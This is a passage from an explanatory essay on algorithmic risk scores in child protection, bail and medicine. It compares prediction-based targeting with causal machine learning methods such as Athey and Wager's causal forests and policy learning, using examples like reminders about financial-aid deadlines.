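Research on written medical guidelines is also divided. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which many doctors' decisions were no better than random. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

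### Two trials in child protection

Child-protection agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can examine closely, so staff have to choose which to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether the workers making that choice had access to an algorithm. In a sample of 4,681, access reduced hospital admissions linked to maltreatment, especially among disadvantaged groups. In January 2025, Grimon and Mills put the fall in child injuries at 29 percent. The February 2026 version of the paper reports a 21 percent fall in admissions for child injuries, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

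*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later referrals for maltreatment fell.

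The hospital results are stronger evidence than later referrals that children were safer. A referral depends on somebody noticing and reporting a problem, and a child in foster care has left the home that prompted the first report. Foster care also has drawbacks, so more placements are not a benefit in themselves.

The trials also differ on race. Grimon and Mills found that access to the algorithm reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, though this does not show that it narrowed them.

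Neither trial supports taking staff out of the decision. Grimon and Mills infer from notes of workers' discussions that the algorithm drew attention to other useful information in the case. In their simulations, workers using the algorithm did better than automation on both efficiency and equity.

### Methods shared with the bail study

The studies of human error use much of the bail study's method. Most studies of what happens when people receive a score address the same question as the bail study but don't use its method, because an experiment can directly compare similar cases with and without the score.

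| Study | What it compares | What it shares with the bail study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rambachan | Judges' choices and predicted risk | New York bail decisions, differences between judges |
| Mullainathan and Obermeyer | Doctors' tests and predicted risk | Risk model, differences between hospital shifts |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges using a score and the score alone | Equal release rates, quasi-random assignment, imitation model |
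| Manchanda and colleagues | Magistrates with one another | Models that imitate judges |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing before and after scores | Question only |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Bail decisions with and without a score | Question only |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists with and without AI | Question only |
| Grimon and Mills | Caseworkers with and without an algorithm | Question only |
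| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors with and without a score | Question only |

### Are the algorithms badly built?

Ludwig and Mullainathan, who both worked on the bail study, accept in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021) that algorithms have disappointed in criminal justice, and they blame the way people build them. Developers often overlook omitted payoff bias and selective labels, and they give too little thought to when a person should override the result. Agencies that buy these tools often can't tell good ones from bad, and no regulator requires a trial first, the way the US Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

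Virginia is a clear case of omitted payoff bias. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had fully complied with the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points.

But the same finding also complicates the results of the bail study. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are lenient with young defendants at bail too, so some of what looked like bad prediction may have been deliberate leniency. New York's flight-risk rule weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, since judges may not have followed the rule. In Virginia, a better-built model might not have helped much. Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending,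 although it could still sort many defendants by risk.

In other cases, the tools predicted well but people used them badly or not at all. The simple points-based score in the mid-Atlantic city performed almost as well as boosted trees like those in the bail study, but most judges still did worse than the score alone. The public defenders ignored a predictor that was more accurate than they were. Ludwig and Mullainathan would count some of this as poor design, because they think developers should plan for how people will use a tool. That advice is reasonable, but it lets almost any failure count as poor design, which makes their explanation hard to disprove.

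Their own New York tool recommended release for nearly equal shares of Black and white defendants, but after judges made their decisions, the release rate was 3 percentage points higher for white defendants.

Ludwig and Mullainathan cite medicine as a field that has done better. In one study of skin-lesion diagnosis, researchers tried several ways of presenting an algorithm's output and found one that let doctors and the algorithm together outperform either alone. The radiology experiment, two years later, gives reason to doubt that medicine has solved the problem of combining the two.

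The child-protection trials are the best support for the view that carefully built tools work better. The Grimon and Mills trial was part of a wider research programme on risk modelling in human services, and its algorithm helped workers make better use of the information they already had. But neither trial compared a carefully built tool with a careless one. The caseworkers may also have had an easier job than Virginia's judges, because protecting the children at greatest risk was already their main goal.

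## How does the approach differ from Susan Athey's causal machine learning?

Ludwig and his co-authors rank people by their risk of a bad outcome, while Susan Athey of Stanford ranks them by how much an action would change the outcome. Her methods are a form of causal machine learning, which adapts machine learning to estimate treatment effects or choose whom to treat. The people at the top of the two rankings can be very different, and critics of the prediction approach think they often are.

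Let Y be the outcome and X a person's recorded traits. The risk for people with traits x is their average outcome:

E[Y | X = x]

To define the effect, let Y(1) be what would happen to a person with the treatment and Y(0) what would happen without it. The average effect for people with traits x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Suppose an office can send only one reminder about a deadline. Ana has an 80 percent chance of missing the deadline, and a reminder would cut that to 78 percent. Ben has a 40 percent chance, and a reminder would cut it to 25 percent. The office would remind Ana if it ranked people by risk, but Ben if it ranked them by how much a reminder would help. Reminding a hundred people like Ana would prevent two missed deadlines, compared with fifteen for a hundred people like Ben.

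Bail escapes this problem because a defendant in jail cannot miss court. If the treatment is jail and Y is a missed appearance, Y(1) is zero for everyone, so

τ(x) = −E[Y(0) | X = x]

Jailing a defendant therefore reduces the chance of a missed appearance by the defendant's full risk if released, so ranking defendants by risk gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of jail. But this covers only the benefit of jail. One defendant may lose a job because of detention while another loses very little, and a forecast of missed appearances does not measure that difference.

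Whether prediction alone is enough also depends on the action. Cook County, which includes Chicago, for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release, which there meant electronic monitoring. A monitored defendant can still miss court, so the effect of monitoring does not simply equal the defendant's risk of missing court. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) estimated that monitoring prevented somewhat more missed appearances among riskier defendants. But they also estimated a larger average effect for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic ones, so people with similar scores could benefit by different amounts. They call the analysis exploratory.

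### How a causal forest works

A risk model is easy to check, because researchers can compare its forecasts with what happened. Nobody can check an estimated effect that way, since each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. The causal forest, which Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed, gets around this by comparing similar people. In outline, it works like this:

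1. Draw a random subsample of people and divide it in two.
2. Use one half to grow a decision tree, which sorts people into small groups by their traits. Choose the splits so that the treatment's effect differs as much as possible between groups.
3. Use the other half to estimate the effect in each group, by subtracting the average outcome of untreated people from that of treated people.
4. Repeat this with many subsamples, and combine the results from all the trees to estimate τ(x).

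Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it uses separate data for the second and third steps. If both steps used the same data, the tree would tend to form groups where the treatment looked powerful by chance, and the estimated effects would reflect that chance. Honesty also lets researchers calculate valid confidence intervals in large samples.

The third step treats each group as a small experiment, which is reasonable if treatment was random. In other data, researchers have to assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, who got treated was unrelated to how they would have fared. An unrecorded trait linked to both, such as the gang tattoos that could bias the bail simulation, would bias this comparison too.

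A later version starts with ordinary prediction. Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, fit one forest to forecast each person's outcome and another to forecast the chance of treatment. They subtract both forecasts from the actual values and estimate effects from what remains. Double machine learning, associated with the econometrician Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, uses the same subtraction to estimate an average effect, and each person's forecasts come from other people's data.

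Athey and Wager applied their causal forest method to simulated data for 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, modelled on a national study that taught pupils that intelligence can develop. They found a large positive average effect but no statistically significant evidence that the effect varied between pupils. A sample large enough to estimate an average effect may be too small to show who benefits most.

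### Choosing a rule for whom to treat

An agency usually needs a rule more than an estimate for every person, and the rule may have to fit a budget or be simple enough for paramedics to apply. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) search a set of allowed rules, Π, for the best one. Each rule π takes a person's traits and returns 1 for treat or 0 for don't treat.

They first give everyone in the data a score, Γᵢ, which estimates the benefit of treating that person minus the cost. The score begins with a model's forecast of the difference that treatment would make. It then corrects the forecast by how far the person's actual outcome was from the predicted one, and the correction is larger if similar people rarely got the same treatment. A score like this is "doubly robust", meaning that its average is still about right if either the outcome model or the model of who gets treated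 is wrong, as long as the other is right. The method then picks the rule in Π that maximises

(1/n) Σ(2π(Xᵢ) − 1)Γᵢ

The term in brackets is +1 for people the rule would treat and −1 for the rest, so a rule does well by treating people with positive scores and leaving out those with negative ones. One person's score is very noisy, but much of the noise cancels out over n people.

Athey and Wager measure success by regret, the difference in expected benefit between the best allowed rule and the one the method picks. Under their assumptions, regret is at most on the order of √(VC(Π)/n), where VC(Π) measures how complex the allowed rules are and n is the sample size. Four times as much data halves this limit, and simpler rules need less data. Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov had already shown a similar result for cases where researchers know each person's chance of treatment, as in an experiment.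 *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Athey and Wager's main advance as extending such guarantees to data where those chances are unknown.

### Gaps between a prediction and a decision

Athey applied the distinction between risk and effect to policy in *Beyond Prediction*, a 2017 article in *Science*. Its abstract, reposted by The Living Library as *beyond prediction using big data for policy problems*, refers to "gaps between making a prediction and making a decision". Writing for Stanford's business school, Chipman (2017) describes two of the article's examples in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*.

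One example is a company deciding which customers to offer a discount to keep them from leaving. Predicting who is likely to leave is easy, but some of those customers will leave whatever the company does. Athey cited a study of one firm in which the customers most likely to leave and those most responsive to the firm's efforts to keep them overlapped by only 50 percent.

The other example is the hip replacement problem from the 2015 paper. A forecast of death can identify patients who shouldn't have the operation, but not which of the others would gain the most. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by excluding the 1.4 percent of patients who died in the first month, because the surgery itself might have killed them. Their check on whether riskier patients had more to gain is less convincing, because it used visits for joint pain, and how much a joint hurts is only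 a rough guide to how much a new one would help. Athey's objection is therefore weak against withholding surgery from people who are about to die, but much stronger against using the same forecast to decide who should get it instead.

Athey seems to accept that division. In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, Athey (2019) describes prediction policy problems, including bail, credit scoring and restaurant inspections, as a successful use of standard machine learning. She writes that people would probably agree that patients who will almost certainly die soon should not get a new hip. But she considers the choice of whom to treat a causal question, which may need an experiment to answer, and she describes causal inference as the main concern of empirical economics.

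The chapter uses hotels to show why better forecasting doesn't solve causal problems. Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so a high price is a good sign that a competitor is nearly full. But a hotel would be badly wrong to conclude that raising its own prices would attract guests. A model with the correct effect of price would fit the historical data worse than one that linked high prices to full hotels. Cross-validation, which favors accurate forecasts, would therefore select the wrong model.

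The two groups have overlapped. Athey credits Mullainathan with contributing to the ideas in the chapter. Wager and Athey mention the surgery problem as a use for their theory, because a doctor who relies on a survival forecast should know how uncertain it is.

### Reminding students about financial aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) compared the two rankings directly in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*. Jann Spiess had also written an overview of machine learning with Mullainathan. Their data came from an experiment that the City University of New York ran with Mullainathan's non-profit, ideas42, on more than 53,000 community college students. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their federal aid applications by a June deadline. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 to 43 percent.

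The researchers then asked how much of that gain the colleges would have kept if they had reminded only half of the students. They could work this out for any ranking because its top half included both students who had received reminders and students who hadn't. They ranked each tenth of the sample with models built on the other nine tenths.

| Which half gets reminders | Share of the full gain | 95 percent confidence interval |
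| --- | --- | --- |
| Students least likely to file | Under a third | – |
| Students chosen at random | About half | – |
| Largest effects, according to a causal forest | 68 percent | 60 to 77 percent |
| Largest effects, according to the combined method | 75 percent | 67 to 84 percent |

Reminding the students least likely to file was less effective than choosing students at random. Many organisations use this kind of targeting, but it raised filing only from 36.5 to about 38.5 percent. Some of these students were probably too unlikely to file for a text message to make much difference. Students who had dropped out, for example, responded less to the reminders.

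The combined method first forecasts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, using data only from students who did not get one. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount, which makes the effect largest for students with middling chances. If a reminder doubled the odds, it would raise a 50 percent chance to 67 percent, but a 5 percent chance to only about 10 and a 95 percent chance to about 97. Researchers then need to estimate only one number from the experiment for the reminder's effect, which is much easier than estimating a separate effect for every kind of student.

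These results support Athey's view that reminders should be targeted by their effect, but they also reveal weaknesses in the causal forest. It exaggerated how much the effect varied between students, with real differences only about 55 to 79 percent as large as estimated. When a large share of students got reminders, starting with the students most likely to file even outperformed the forest. A simple risk ranking could therefore have worked well, but only by putting the lowest-risk students first instead of the obvious choice, the highest-risk students. Athey and colleagues needed the experiment to find that out.

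Ranking by risk does not always cost so much. For workplace inspections, the two rankings gave nearly the same result.

### Are pure prediction problems rare?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that few real problems are like the umbrella problem. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases of machine learning being used to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, and examined eight closely. They say they encountered no problem in which the best intervention could be found without causal modelling.

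In one of their examples, an algorithm flags a student as likely to drop out, but the student is moving to another city, so extra tutoring would be wasted. They also point out that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances. This is a good objection to the bail study, which compares only jail and release. A court that considers only which defendants are risky enough to jail may overlook text message reminders.

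Wang and colleagues object that the 2015 analysis of surgery uses the same twelve-month cut-off for everyone, even though patients recover at different speeds and may value the operation differently. They accept that their objection is weaker if the algorithm only redirects operations from the riskiest 1 percent.

However, their standard is so demanding that almost nothing counts as a prediction problem under it. Bail does count under the narrower test of whether a forecast can improve the choice between jail and release, even if a third option would be better still. They also chose the eight cases for their importance, so the cases aren't evidence of how common such problems are.

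Still, Kleinberg and colleagues seem to have drawn the category too widely in their 2015 paper, judging by their own examples. They proposed forecasting how long people will be unemployed, to help those people decide how much to save and how to look for work. Deciding how much to save is much like deciding whether to take an umbrella, but a better job search can shorten unemployment, so deciding how to search also needs a causal estimate. They also proposed identifying high-risk young people for help, which raises the same problem as the reminders.

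Targeting people by a predicted outcome can miss those whom a service would help most. A US programme scored people claiming unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on them, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. According to Liu and colleagues, a study of the programme found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

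All four researchers behind *Against Predictive Optimization* also co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues, which has 35 authors and takes a more moderate position. Liu and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for umbrella-like decisions, as long as the decision-maker already knows the payoff to each choice. Prediction can also be enough when an action works so well that differences between people hardly matter. Their example is a Los Angeles County programme that offers cash to people at high risk of homelessness. If the money nearly always keeps people housed, ranking by risk finds the right people, but someone has to establish that it works that well. Jail is an extreme case, since it prevents every missed court appearance.

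Liu and colleagues also see good reasons to rank by risk even when effects differ. Effects are much harder to estimate, and a society may want to help the people in greatest need first, even if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. They ask agencies to defend that choice openly on moral grounds rather than present it as efficient.

The bail team had already conceded some of this when it ruled out sentencing and called for pilots to see how judges would respond to a score. Kleinberg and colleagues say in the bail study's abstract that getting value from machine learning requires "being clear about the link between predictions and decisions". Giving a judge a score is a treatment, so its effect is a causal question even if the bail decision is a prediction problem. The child-protection trials addressed that question for caseworkers and supervisors.
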